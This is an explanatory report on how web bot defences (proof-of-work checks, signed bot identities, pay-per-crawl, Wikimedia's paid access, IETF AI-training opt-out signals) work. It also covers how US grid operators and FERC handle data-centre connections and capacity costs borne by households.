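A proof-of-work check has the visitor's computer solve a puzzle instead of the visitor. The best known is Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in 2025. When a browser requests a page, Anubis first sends it a short random text and a small program. The program adds a number to the text and runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits, called a hash. It tries one number after another until the hash starts with enough zeros.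 Nobody knows how to predict a hash without calculating it, so the search takes many attempts, but the server can check the answer with one calculation. Anubis then gives the browser a cookie, a small stored pass, so the browser doesn't have to solve another puzzle until the cookie expires.

Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so the chance that the first *d* digits are all zero is 1 in 16^d. The expected number of hashes is therefore

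E = 16^d

which is 65,536 for four zeros and about a million for five.

The table compares the delay for one reader with the bill for a crawler that fetches ten million pages and solves a new puzzle for each. Its figures are based on speeds of 100,000 hashes a second on an old phone, 1 million on a laptop, and 10 million on one processor core of a rented server at 5 cents an hour. Real machines differ, but not enough to change the conclusion.

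| Leading zeros | Expected hashes | Wait on an old phone | Wait on a laptop | Crawler's bill for ten million pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.7 seconds | 0.07 seconds | $0.91 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 10 seconds | 1 second | $15 |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 2.8 minutes | 17 seconds | $233 |
| 7 | 268,435,456 | 45 minutes | 4.5 minutes | $3,728 |

At four leading zeros, ten million pages take about 655 billion hashes, or 18 hours of work for one core. At five zeros, the crawler pays only $15 for the same pages, while a phone user waits 10 seconds on average. The wait varies by chance, and roughly one phone visitor in 20 would wait over half a minute.

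If the owner wanted the crawl to cost $10,000, or a tenth of a cent per page, each puzzle would need about 720 million hashes, which would take the old phone two hours. The reader would have to wait that long, while the crawler would pay only for processor time, which is extremely cheap. A crawler can also spread the work over a hundred cores. If it keeps its cookies and loads 100 pages with each one, the $15 falls to 15 cents.

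No proof-of-work difficulty setting burdens a well-funded crawler while staying easy for a person with an old phone. Proof of work does stop programs that don't run JavaScript, and it hinders swarms that pose as a new visitor with each request, since they can't reuse a cookie. That may be enough to relieve an overloaded site for some time. But it works mainly because scraper developers haven't bothered to add a solver, which a competent programmer could do in an afternoon.

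For most readers, the check causes only a short pause on the first visit. But it usually needs JavaScript and cookies, so people who have very old browsers, or who have turned either off for privacy, may be unable to reach the page. An archive's crawler that can't run the program may save the puzzle instead of the article. The check is easier for blind readers than a CAPTCHA because it doesn't require them to see anything.

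There are few measurements of how many people these checks turn away. Server logs don't help much, because a reader who gives up at the puzzle leaves much the same trace as a bot that fails it. The site's owner sees only that traffic has dropped.

### Signed identities for honest bots

A site owner who wants to admit some bots needs better proof of their identity than a name or a published list of addresses. A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that the bot's operator holds a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on its own domain. The bot signs each request with the private key, so an impostor that copies the bot's name still can't produce its signature. In the version described in an IETF draft, the request also includes a line giving the public key's location, so the server can check the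 signature at once.

A signature shows who sent a request, but badly behaved companies can sign their requests too. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page excludes any system for rating bots and any technique for telling unsigned bots from people. Signing therefore does nothing directly about the swarms, but a site owner who can recognise welcome bots can treat the remaining suspicious traffic more harshly.

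That harshness could affect the wrong visitors. If large sites came to refuse any automated request without a signature they recognised, a student's script or a small archive would need to be on somebody's list of recognised senders. The charter commits the group to addressing effects on the openness of the web and to avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and limit its rate, without tying any request to a particular sender. This matters for people too, since a growing number of bots fetch pages on one person's behalf.

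The work is late. The charter's target for sending the main specifications to the IETF's steering group was April 2026, but on 22 July the working group was still discussing individual authors' proposals. The IETF (2026) agenda gave 40 minutes to signatures and 40 to the anonymous alternative. Some companies already use signatures without waiting for a standard.

### Charging by the page

A site that can identify crawlers can charge them. The web's basic protocol has long included an error code, 402, that means "payment required", but hardly anyone used it. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay per crawl, a service that uses this code and lets site owners set a price per page. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the code and the price, and the crawler can repeat the request with a line accepting the charge. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site.

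Charging crawlers avoids the main defect of proof of work. At a tenth of a cent per page, the ten-million-page crawl costs $10,000, the site owner gets the money, and the reader with the old phone pays nothing and doesn't have to wait. Charging also protects capacity when crawlers refuse to pay, because they don't get the page. A site with few pages that AI companies want won't earn much, but it may still get less crawler traffic.

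Charging scrapers works only as well as a site can detect the ones that pretend to be people, so the companies most likely to pay are those that were already willing to identify themselves. Charging could also exclude people who have good reasons to scrape but little money. A historian who wants 100,000 pages would owe $100 at a tenth of a cent per page and $1,000 at a full cent, unless the site's owner makes an exception.

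### Wikimedia's paid access

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its text for free, including companies that train AI models, so the Wikimedia Foundation can't charge for the content. Instead, it charges heavy users for delivery through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service that gives them access suited to their needs. The service's customers include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, publicly urged AI companies to stop scraping and pay for the service.

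Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, think these paid agreements come uncomfortably close to enclosure, the process in which landowners fenced off shared fields for private gain. Volunteers contributed on the understanding that no single party could own the result. AI companies turn that work into private models worth billions, and contributors have no way to permit public uses while refusing corporate ones. Khattar and Kostakis consider this legal but unethical. In their view, the agreements make this arrangement permanent, with the commons supplying the raw material and the companies keeping the profit. The Foundation also comes to depend on its most demanding users, who gain influence over the project because they can threaten to leave.

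Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation write, "Our content is free, our infrastructure is not". They say that putting Wikipedia behind a wall would contradict its mission, but that heavy users of its servers should help pay for them. They plan to keep preferential access for human readers and for uses that serve the mission, set tiers for everyone else, and move high-volume users to channels that cost less to run.

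The two sides are closer than the word "enclosure" suggests. Khattar and Kostakis accept that charging AI companies for high-volume use is "a minimal condition for reciprocity". They object to deals that are secret, concentrated among a few customers and negotiated without real community oversight. They suggest reserving some of the revenue for smaller language editions, capping the share of the budget that comes from any one company or industry, and seeking more public and philanthropic money. They also concede that relying on donations alone is risky. OpenSSL, software that protects much of the Internet's traffic, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a severe flaw in it in 2014.

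Enclosure seems wrong as a description of access. Nobody has lost the right to read or copy Wikipedia, and if the companies pay for the capacity they use, readers and donors are better off than when crawlers used it for free. Khattar and Kostakis are also wrong that the Foundation turned to paid access only after the bandwidth crisis, since it launched its paid Enterprise service in 2021. Their concern about dependence is more persuasive, though it is mostly about the future, because individual donors still supply almost all of Wikimedia's revenue. A cap on corporate money would be easy to adopt now but much harder once the budget relied on that money.

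Petrillo and Müller acknowledge that limits aimed at abusive bots can affect everyone who reuses the content. If free automated access became so slow that only paying customers could work with Wikipedia in bulk, researchers and volunteer toolmakers would lose access they now have, and the charge of enclosure would be much stronger.

### A shared way to refuse AI training

The IETF is also trying to extend robots.txt so that an owner can say what a crawler may do with a page after fetching it. Its AI Preferences group began in January 2025 and was due to finish that August. When the group asked for final objections in September, several participants raised fundamental ones. The chairs explained in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout, as do translation and accessibility tools,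 so a rule against "AI" could also affect them. The group started again with categories based on purpose, and its new deadline is August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page.

The group missed that one as well. At a meeting in March 2026, according to IETF minutes, the chair said members had taken many of the contentious terms out of the vocabulary. The August draft by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, had only two categories, AI training and search. Their September version put a third back:

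- AI training means using a page to adjust a generative model, one that produces text, images or other content.
- AI use means feeding a page to such a model when the user didn't supply the page directly, as when a chatbot looks something up.
- Search means helping people find the page, with a link to it. Excerpts count as search but summaries don't.

If a website permits search but refuses training, its content can still be used to train a model that serves only the search application. Keller and Thomson warn that none of this text has the group's consensus, and that preferences "are not a security mechanism", because recipients can choose whether to follow them.

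On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead without the group and announced support for *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a proposal by Kelley, an Anthropic employee. Under the proposal, a site owner writes a robots.txt entry in the existing grammar but replaces the crawler's name with a standard token for a purpose, such as AI training. One entry then covers every participating company, and crawlers already in use can read it with little change. The proposal has no formal standing, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 such drafts each year. But Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, expects that adoption by these four companies could make it the standard in practice, whatever the group decides. All four have committed to support it by 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls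 the effort voluntary and says the company's existing crawler controls will stay.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so site owners who rely on them will have to switch. Google will also apply the token to pages that its Gemini model looks up to support an answer. Cooper mainly criticizes the proposal for having no matching signal for search, although two of its backers run almost the entire web search market, and for coming when the industry's attention has moved from training to answering questions with live pages.

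The signal would probably do little to relieve an overloaded server, even if every company honoured it, because it governs what happens to a page after a crawler has fetched it. Search crawlers would still have to fetch the page. Companies would have less reason to send crawlers that collect only training data, but site owners can already turn away the well-behaved ones by name.

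## How does a data centre get a place on the grid, and who has to wait?

An electric utility mostly decides whether to serve a customer just once, before the customer connects, whereas a website's owner can refuse a crawler at any request. The utility's process can take years, and later applicants have to fit in around the customers already connected.

### From request to power

A developer first asks the local utility for a number of megawatts at a particular site by a particular date. Engineers add that demand to a computer model of the network and look for lines or transformers that would overload at the busiest hour, usually assuming that one other piece of equipment has already failed. If they find any, they list the upgrades needed, such as thicker wires, another transformer or a new line. The developer and the utility then sign an agreement on who builds the upgrades and who pays.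 Once the work is done, the site starts to draw power, often in stages over several years.

Grid upgrades tend to take longest. A developer can build a data centre in about two years, but a new high-voltage line can take a decade, largely because of the time needed to get permits and land.

That study covers only the wires. The region also needs enough power stations to meet peak demand, and a data centre can pass the study even if the region is running short of generation. Much of the argument in PJM is about whether a data centre should have to wait because of such a shortage.

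PJM itself has no queue for new demand, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Utilities tell PJM how much large load they expect, and PJM adds that to its forecast. When a utility needs to use the long-distance lines more, it either requests transmission service or notifies PJM that its existing service will cover a new load. Power plants do wait in a PJM queue, where engineers study them in three phases.

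### Requests that may never become buildings

A developer who doesn't know which utility will be quickest has good reason to apply to several. If a company that wants one 300-megawatt data centre applies to five utilities, their lists will show 1,500 megawatts of demand, and four of them will study, and perhaps start building for, a customer who never arrives. Other applicants are speculators who hold an option on some land and hope to sell the site with its place in line. When either kind of applicant drops out late, engineers may have to redo the studies for everyone behind them in line.

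Applying is also cheap. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, charges a $10,000 fee and takes a $100,000 deposit for the main study of a large load, plus another $200,000 if the load needs a detailed electrical simulation. FERC accepted these terms in January 2026 and expected the deposits to discourage speculative requests. They probably do discourage applicants who have little more than an option on a piece of land, but they would hardly matter to a serious company hedging between sites. A 300-megawatt data centre costs something like $3 billion before anyone installs a computer, and five applications at SPP's basic rate come to $550,000, or about 0.02 per cent of that.

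PJM now wants firm commitments, such as a signed service or construction contract, behind the demand forecast for the next few years. Utilities also had to ask their large customers whether they had made duplicate requests elsewhere, and PJM hired a consultant, Charles River Associates, to judge how much data-centre demand is likely to appear.

FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 of them. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and 32 gigawatts is about a fifth of PJM's 2024 peak. AES Ohio, a utility around Dayton, expects 6.3 gigawatts of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its own peak.

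These forecasts change a lot. ComEd, which serves northern Illinois, told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of extra demand by 2040, 6 gigawatts more than it had reported a year earlier. In January 2026 PJM lowered its forecast of the 2030 peak by 875 megawatts, less than 3 per cent of the expected growth. By August it said data-centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM's backstop plan was to buy new generating capacity outside the usual capacity auction, with an initial target of 6,800 megawatts. Utilities then cut their large-load forecasts, and analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

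The target measures the gap between two much larger numbers, so a small cut to the forecast could reduce it by 91 per cent. If each megawatt off the forecast took a megawatt off the target, the utilities removed about 6,200 megawatts, or roughly 4 per cent of PJM's current peak. An error of that size is easy to make when nobody knows which applications are real, and it can determine whether the region appears to be badly short of power or to have almost enough.

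### What first come, first served does to everyone else

Suppose a substation has 100 megawatts to spare. In January a data centre books 90 of them, and in March a factory books 8. In June a housing developer asks for 5 megawatts, enough for about 2,500 homes that each draw 2 kilowatts at the busiest hour. Only 2 megawatts are left, so the homes must wait perhaps five years for a new transformer. Meanwhile the data centre draws 20 megawatts in its first year and may never draw more than 50. If the housing developer had applied the previous December, the homes would have connected and the factory would be waiting instead.

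A first come, first served queue spares the utility from judging whose need matters more, and it is hard to corrupt. But it favours applicants who can apply early and ask for a lot. A data-centre company can book power years before it builds, while a housebuilder often applies only after getting planning permission, and a bus company may not know how much power its depot needs until it has ordered electric buses. By the test used for the other systems, this is a reallocation, because those who apply later get their share later.

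West London is the best-known case. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that developers in Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow might have to wait until 2035 for new connections to the grid. Data centres had clustered there because fibre-optic cables run along the M4 motorway, and they had taken up much of the spare capacity. The 2035 date was a worst case, as the Authority and the network companies later got many schemes moving by letting smaller ones go ahead and phasing in the demand of larger ones. Still, housing had ended up behind data centres in the queue, though no public body had decided that it should.

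The Netherlands has a much longer queue, and data centres explain less of it. Dutch network companies counted nearly 12,000 large users waiting for a connection or more capacity in 2025, including factories, shops and public buildings. Industry was switching from gas to electricity, drivers were buying electric cars, and solar farms were competing for the same wires. In response, the Dutch regulator has since 2024 allowed network companies to move projects that relieve congestion up the queue, along with security and emergency services and basic needs such as housing, schools and drinking water.

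In Dublin, mainly data centres had to wait. Data centres across Ireland used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity by 2023, and the grid operator, EirGrid, feared shortages around the capital. After the Irish regulator tightened its rules in 2021, new data centres found it almost impossible to connect there. The regulator began allowing connections again in December 2025, on the condition that new data centres bring generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand.

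Some operators have changed how the queue works without ranking the users. Under the "first-ready, first-served" approach that PJM adopted for power plants, an applicant keeps its place only if it shows by set dates that it has the land, money and complete paperwork to build. This removes speculators but can also remove real projects. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* describes how Oklo, a nuclear developer, applied in April 2026 to connect a 750-megawatt project. PJM found six faults in the application and, after Oklo answered those, listed five more possible ones. In August, PJM removed the project from that round of studies. Oklo complained to FERC, which found in September that Oklo had not shown that PJM broke its rules.

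### Buying a power plant's output

A data centre can avoid some of the wait for power lines by sitting next to a power plant and drawing directly from it, an arrangement called co-location. Nuclear plants are attractive because they run day and night without emitting carbon dioxide. People disagree about whether these deals take power away from other customers or get new supply built sooner.

The question became urgent with a deal at Susquehanna, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that can produce about 2,500 megawatts. In March 2024 its main owner, Talen Energy, sold an adjoining data-centre campus to Amazon for $650 million and agreed to supply it with up to 960 megawatts. The plant's connection agreement already allowed 300 megawatts of demand on its own side of the meter, and PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480. Two large utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected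 that the data centre would still depend on the grid while avoiding its charges, which could shift as much as $140 million a year to other customers. Talen replied that power that never left the site didn't use the grid.

FERC rejected the amendment in November 2024 by two votes to one. The majority found that PJM had not shown why this agreement needed to depart from its standard contract. FERC declined to reverse the decision in April 2025. Two months later, Talen and Amazon announced a different contract for up to 1,920 megawatts until 2042. The power was due to travel over the public grid once the local lines had been rearranged.

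The new contract commits about three-quarters of the plant's output to Amazon, twice as much as the first contract did. So the case settled how the power would travel and which charges would apply, while the amount left for others fell.

A 960-megawatt data centre drawing on the Susquehanna plant leaves the same supply for everyone else whether it connects behind the meter or through the grid. If it connects behind the meter, the plant sends 1,540 megawatts to everyone else. If it connects to the grid, the plant sends out all 2,500 megawatts and the data centre takes 960 of them, which again leaves 1,540. The objection that co-location removes supply is therefore an objection to any new demand without new supply, however it connects. The objection about grid charges is separate and stronger.

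The effect on other customers therefore depends mostly on whether the plant would have run anyway. Microsoft's 2024 contract with Constellation is meant to restart a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which would add supply. Meta's 2025 contract for the output of the Clinton plant in Illinois supports a reactor that came close to closing in 2017, so its effect depends on what would have happened without Meta, which can only be guessed. Susquehanna was already running and had customers. Defenders of such deals can argue, perhaps rightly, that the money encourages owners to enlarge old plants and build new ones, but other customers bear the shortage in the years before that capacity opens.

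The case for co-location is stronger when the power plant is new. In a proposal sent to FERC in October 2025, the US Department of Energy said that putting a large load beside a new plant could reduce the grid upgrades that either would need alone. Power that the load uses on site doesn't have to travel over the grid.

### The three new services

In February 2025 FERC opened a wider inquiry into PJM's rules, and on 18 December it found them unjust and unreasonable because they did not make clear what terms applied to co-located demand. PJM also had no suitable service for customers that wanted to take only a little power from the grid. FERC ordered it to create three new services alongside the full service it already offered.

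Mondaq's *FERC orders PJM to revise tariff to accommodate co-located load arrangement* gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt data centre with 900 megawatts of its own generation. The table shows how the four services apply to that site.

| Service | What the site can take from the grid | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Full network service (existing) | Up to 1,000 MW at any time | Waits for all the upgrades |
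| Interim service (new) | Up to 1,000 MW, with interruptions | Ends when the upgrades are finished |
| Firm contract demand (new) | 100 MW at any time | Equipment on site holds it to 100 MW |
| Non-firm contract demand (new) | An agreed amount, when lines have room and there is no emergency | Equipment on site limits what it takes |

Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains that the interim service lets a large data centre connect early if it accepts interruptions, when it would otherwise probably have to wait for every necessary upgrade. The other two services suit a site that intends to supply most of its own power permanently. A non-firm customer pays no charge for generating capacity, because PJM doesn't have to count its demand when planning how many power plants the region needs, according to BCLP's *FERC directs PJM to facilitate faster integration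 of large electric loads*.

The limiting equipment addresses a problem FERC had noticed in the old rules, which let a customer subtract its own generation from its demand. This was sensible for buildings with rooftop solar panels. For the site in the example, however, the grid would plan for only 100 megawatts of demand, and if the site's own plant broke down, it would suddenly draw 1,000. Under firm contract demand, the site has to shed 900 megawatts instead.

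In June 2026, FERC confirmed its view of the old rules and set terms for the new services, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC addresses arguments on rehearing and requires additional PJM tariff revisions* (2026). None of these services restores what an existing plant used to sell to others, so if the 900 megawatts come from such a plant, the region still has to replace them.

### Can PJM make a data centre wait for new power plants?

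PJM's independent market monitor, an outside body that watches its markets for unfair prices and conduct, asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large data centres only when it has enough transmission and generation to serve them reliably. The monitor also wanted PJM to write this limit into its rules, and argued that PJM's failure to enforce it was unjust and unreasonable.

On 23 March 2026 FERC unanimously denied the complaint. Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, whoever challenges existing rules has to prove that they are unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, or that the operator is breaking them. FERC found that the monitor had not proved this, according to *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*, a summary by New York's reliability council (NYSRC). RTO Insider reported a further reason for the denial, which was that national reliability standards require PJM to calculate how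 much capacity it needs and identify any shortfall, but not to resolve it.

FERC called the complaint procedurally inadequate and added that this had nothing to do with the gravity of the issues, so the ruling is weak evidence against the monitor's idea. The idea is appealing because if a region has power for 100 customers, connecting a 101st makes everyone's supply less certain. One practical objection is that local utilities connect customers, and state laws often require them to serve whoever asks. Another is that investors build power plants when they see demand coming, so a strict limit on new connections could delay the supply needed to lift it.

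By then PJM was working on a milder version. PJM reported that its members had spent three months on the problem and produced 12 proposals, none of which won a supermajority in an advisory vote. Its board chose its own plan in January 2026. PJM then proposed that large loads bring their own new capacity. Under the proposal, those that didn't could still connect but would have their power cut back when supply was short.

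On 9 October, FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan but kept its definition of a large load and its registry of such loads. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. Under the plan, two otherwise identical data centres would get different service depending on when they arrived and what they had built.

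After the March and October decisions, PJM has no duty to hold data centres back until there is enough generation, and FERC has rejected its main attempt to put data centres without new generation at a disadvantage. PJM can try again with a different design, and states can impose conditions on the utilities they regulate. Ireland could adopt its rule more simply because a single national regulator covers both the grid and retail supply.

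### The June orders and the November replies

The Department of Energy's October 2025 proposal had pressed FERC to write one set of national rules for loads of 20 megawatts or more, with the new customers paying the whole cost of network upgrades, according to White & Case. FERC chose a different route. On 18 June 2026 it issued six separate orders, one to each regional grid operator it regulates, telling them to defend their existing rules or change them. Its working definition of a large load starts at 50 megawatts. FERC listed five areas for reform:

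- efficient procedures for applying for transmission service and studying the requests, including alternatives to building conventional lines;
- openness about transmission costs, and safeguards against shifting them to other customers;
- rules for co-location and for generation on the customer's side of the meter;
- new services for large loads that can cut their use when asked;
- a way to study power plants that serve a large load beside them or close by.

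FERC also gave the operators 30 days to explain how they would find enough generation for existing and new large loads. It told them to avoid disrupting deals already under way, so the projects at the front of the line will largely keep the terms they negotiated. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to produce them, as Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

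SPP had already given FERC a model for several of these reforms. Its conditional service, which FERC had accepted two weeks earlier, lets a large load connect with interruptible service for up to seven years while it arranges permanent supply. SPP also has a separate, faster study for power plants that serve a particular large load and are within two substations of it.

The 60-day deadline in the June orders would have fallen in August, but the main replies came on 16 November. PJM's was the most ambitious. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) describes a single process that would study power plants and large loads together and take one year instead of two. Applicants would have to put up money and prove their readiness earlier than they do now. States would see which upgrades data centres had caused, so that they could bill the data centres for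 them.

New England's grid operator took a narrower approach, proposing a new application process for large loads from June 2027. Applicants would pay a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). Customers without firm service would have to reduce their electricity use when the wholesale price passed $250 a megawatt-hour. Other operators concentrated on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and showing costs more clearly, as Howland (2026) noted in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

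Large buyers of electricity dislike PJM's plan. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, called it a "mega queue" that would slow both new power plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want quick connections, but the worry is reasonable. Studying a plant and a nearby data centre together can show that they need fewer new lines, but if the plant drops out, the data centre's results may no longer hold. A one-year process will work only if the deposits and readiness tests remove most of the doubtful projects before the main study.

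PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. The plan covers power plants and large loads, so a housing estate or a bus depot would still apply to its local utility. Whether it had to wait would depend partly on how much of the nearest substation's capacity a larger customer had already reserved.

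## Do households pay for the grid capacity that data centres use?

Since June 2025, households across much of the region where PJM runs the grid have been paying for part of the capacity that data centres use. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed, and in some states growing demand seems to have lowered prices. A large new customer can raise other people's bills by pushing up the price in a capacity auction, where a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. It may also need new transmission lines, whose cost the utility spreads over all customers. Or it may cut its demand or leave after the utility has built equipment for it, and the remaining customers then have to pay the rest of the cost.

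### How an auction passes the cost on

PJM forecasts the highest demand for a year that starts in June, adds a reserve, and asks plant owners what they would accept for promising to be available. It takes the cheapest offers until it has enough, then pays every accepted owner the price of the last offer it took, so an owner who would have accepted $20 gets the same price as one who asked for $250.

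Suppose a region needs 100,000 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt-day. New data centres raise demand to 105,000 megawatts. The cheap plants are already taken, so the extra 5,000 megawatts come from owners who want $250.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-day | $100 | $250 | +$150 |
| Existing customers pay, per day | $10 million | $25 million | +$15 million |
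| Data centres pay, per day | $0 | $1.25 million | +$1.25 million |
| Total per day | $10 million | $26.25 million | +$16.25 million |

Existing customers need the same capacity as before, but they pay 92 per cent of the increase, or about $5.5 billion over a year. A home that draws 2 kilowatts at the busiest hour pays about $183 a year for capacity instead of $73. The data centres pay the full market price for everything they use. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of power plants that were already running.

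High prices are supposed to be temporary because they attract investors, who build new plants, and the price falls again. How much households lose depends on how long that takes.

### What PJM's auctions have cost

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the price and total value of each auction.

| Auction held | Year covered | Price per megawatt-day | Total value | Reliability target |
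|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | Met |
| July 2024 | 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | Met |
| July 2025 | 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | Met |
| December 2025 | 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | Missed by 6,517 MW |
| July 2026 | 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | Missed by 6,831 MW |

The December 2025 auction was the first to miss its target since PJM created the system in 2007. The target is enough capacity to limit shortages to about one day in ten years. The shortfall leaves a reserve of under 15 per cent, where PJM wanted 20, but it doesn't mean there will be blackouts.

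For the home that draws 2 kilowatts, the capacity price rose from about $21 a year to about $237. That is only a rough guide, because PJM's total isn't the same as what customers pay. Some utilities own their power plants or bought capacity earlier under long contracts, so the auction price hardly affects their customers. New Jersey is at the other extreme because suppliers there rely on PJM's markets. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for the state's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) estimate that average electricity bills rose by 17 to 20 per cent in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

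Prices in the last three auctions would have been higher without a cap, which grew out of an agreement between PJM and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania. The market monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over its first two auctions, according to Utility Dive. For the third, PJM's simulation without a cap gave a price of $554.72 across most of the region and a total of $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual total. So the cap has probably helped households more than any remedy aimed at data centres.

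PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment, but in its simulation without the cap, buyers would have paid $13.3 billion more for only 77 more megawatts. This is weak evidence that the cap does no harm, because nobody knows what owners would have offered without it, and investors look at prices over many years. However, two years of prices around ten times the old level had also brought little new capacity. New plants and upgrades to old ones contributed 525 megawatts to the July 2026 auction, less than a tenth of the shortfall. Lahvis and colleagues blamed slow permits, a worldwide shortage of equipment for gas-fired plants, and a price guaranteed for only one year, too short to reassure a developer borrowing for thirty.

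### How much of the increase is due to data centres?

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, recalculates each auction without data-centre demand and compares the totals. For the December 2025 auction, it attributed $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion total to data centres. By that estimate, they made up 40 per cent of the bill and raised it by about 66 per cent. BTW Media reported the monitor's estimate for July 2026 as $6.3 billion, and for the last four auctions as $29.4 billion out of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent. On these figures, data centres account for somewhat less than $90 of the $237 that the 2-kilowatt home pays.

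About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion came from data centres that had not been built yet. PJM has to buy capacity ahead of time, so its customers pay for a forecast that may prove wrong. PJM Power Providers Group (2026), which represents plant owners, acknowledged that forecasting too much demand can raise consumers' costs, but noted that PJM later holds smaller auctions to adjust how much capacity it has bought. Those auctions let PJM sell back capacity it no longer needs, but customers still pay the price that the inflated forecast helped to set for the rest.

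The monitor's method has weaknesses too. It counts what the data centres pay for their own capacity, though in the invented auction that was only 8 per cent of the increase. It also assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without the data centres, but some would probably have closed old plants instead.

A more serious problem is that several causes can each be responsible for the whole increase. Suppose the invented region had also just lost 5,000 megawatts of old plants. The price would still be $100 if either those plants had stayed open or the data centres had not come, so the monitor's method would attribute the full $16.25 million a day to whichever cause it removed. Something like this happened in the July 2024 auction. PJM had just changed how much capacity it credits to each type of power plant, which made many plants count for less, and at the time the monitor held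 PJM's rules responsible for much of the price rise.

The 46 per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much smaller the bills would have been without data centres, but it doesn't show how much data centres are to blame. There is little dispute that they raised the bills. Lahvis and colleagues, who work for a regulator and don't run the market, also concluded that data centres are the main cause of the region's present risk of shortage. Since the price has been at the cap in three auctions, extra demand can no longer raise it and instead increases the shortfall, an effect the monitor's dollar figures leave out.

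### Lines, substations and equipment that nobody uses

Utilities pass the cost of transmission lines on to households less visibly. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on a line that it needs only because of a 300-megawatt data centre, and that the line costs $60 million a year in interest, depreciation, profit and upkeep. If the utility splits this annual cost according to each customer's share of a 10,300-megawatt peak, the data centre pays $1.7 million and everyone else pays $58.3 million. A home that uses 2 kilowatts at the peak pays about $12 a year for this one line.

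Utilities share costs this way because a line usually helps many customers, and working out who benefits from each one would be slow and contentious. The approach works less well when a single customer is the reason for the line. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states were passing on to customers more than $4 billion for connecting data centres in the previous year. Customers, including the data centres themselves, will pay that total over decades.

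In its June 2026 orders, FERC asked grid operators for safeguards against this kind of cost shifting. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states thought the order to PJM left out the main issue, which is who pays for network upgrades. FERC can't settle this alone, because state commissions decide how each utility divides its transmission bill among homes, shops and data centres.

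Other customers can also end up paying when a project shrinks or leaves. Suppose a utility builds a $200 million substation for a data centre that has asked for 300 megawatts. To recover the cost, it needs $24 million a year, so it charges the data centre $80,000 a year per megawatt. Then the company builds only a third of what it planned, perhaps because newer chips need less power or because it has found a better site. It now pays $8 million a year, and other customers, who never needed the substation, pay the remaining $16 million.

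### When a large customer lowers other people's bills

A big new customer also helps to pay for things the utility has already built. In 2025 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that between 2019 and 2024 electricity prices tended to fall, after inflation, in the states where demand grew most. On average, 10 per cent more demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents a kilowatt-hour lower. Demand grew and prices fell in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state.

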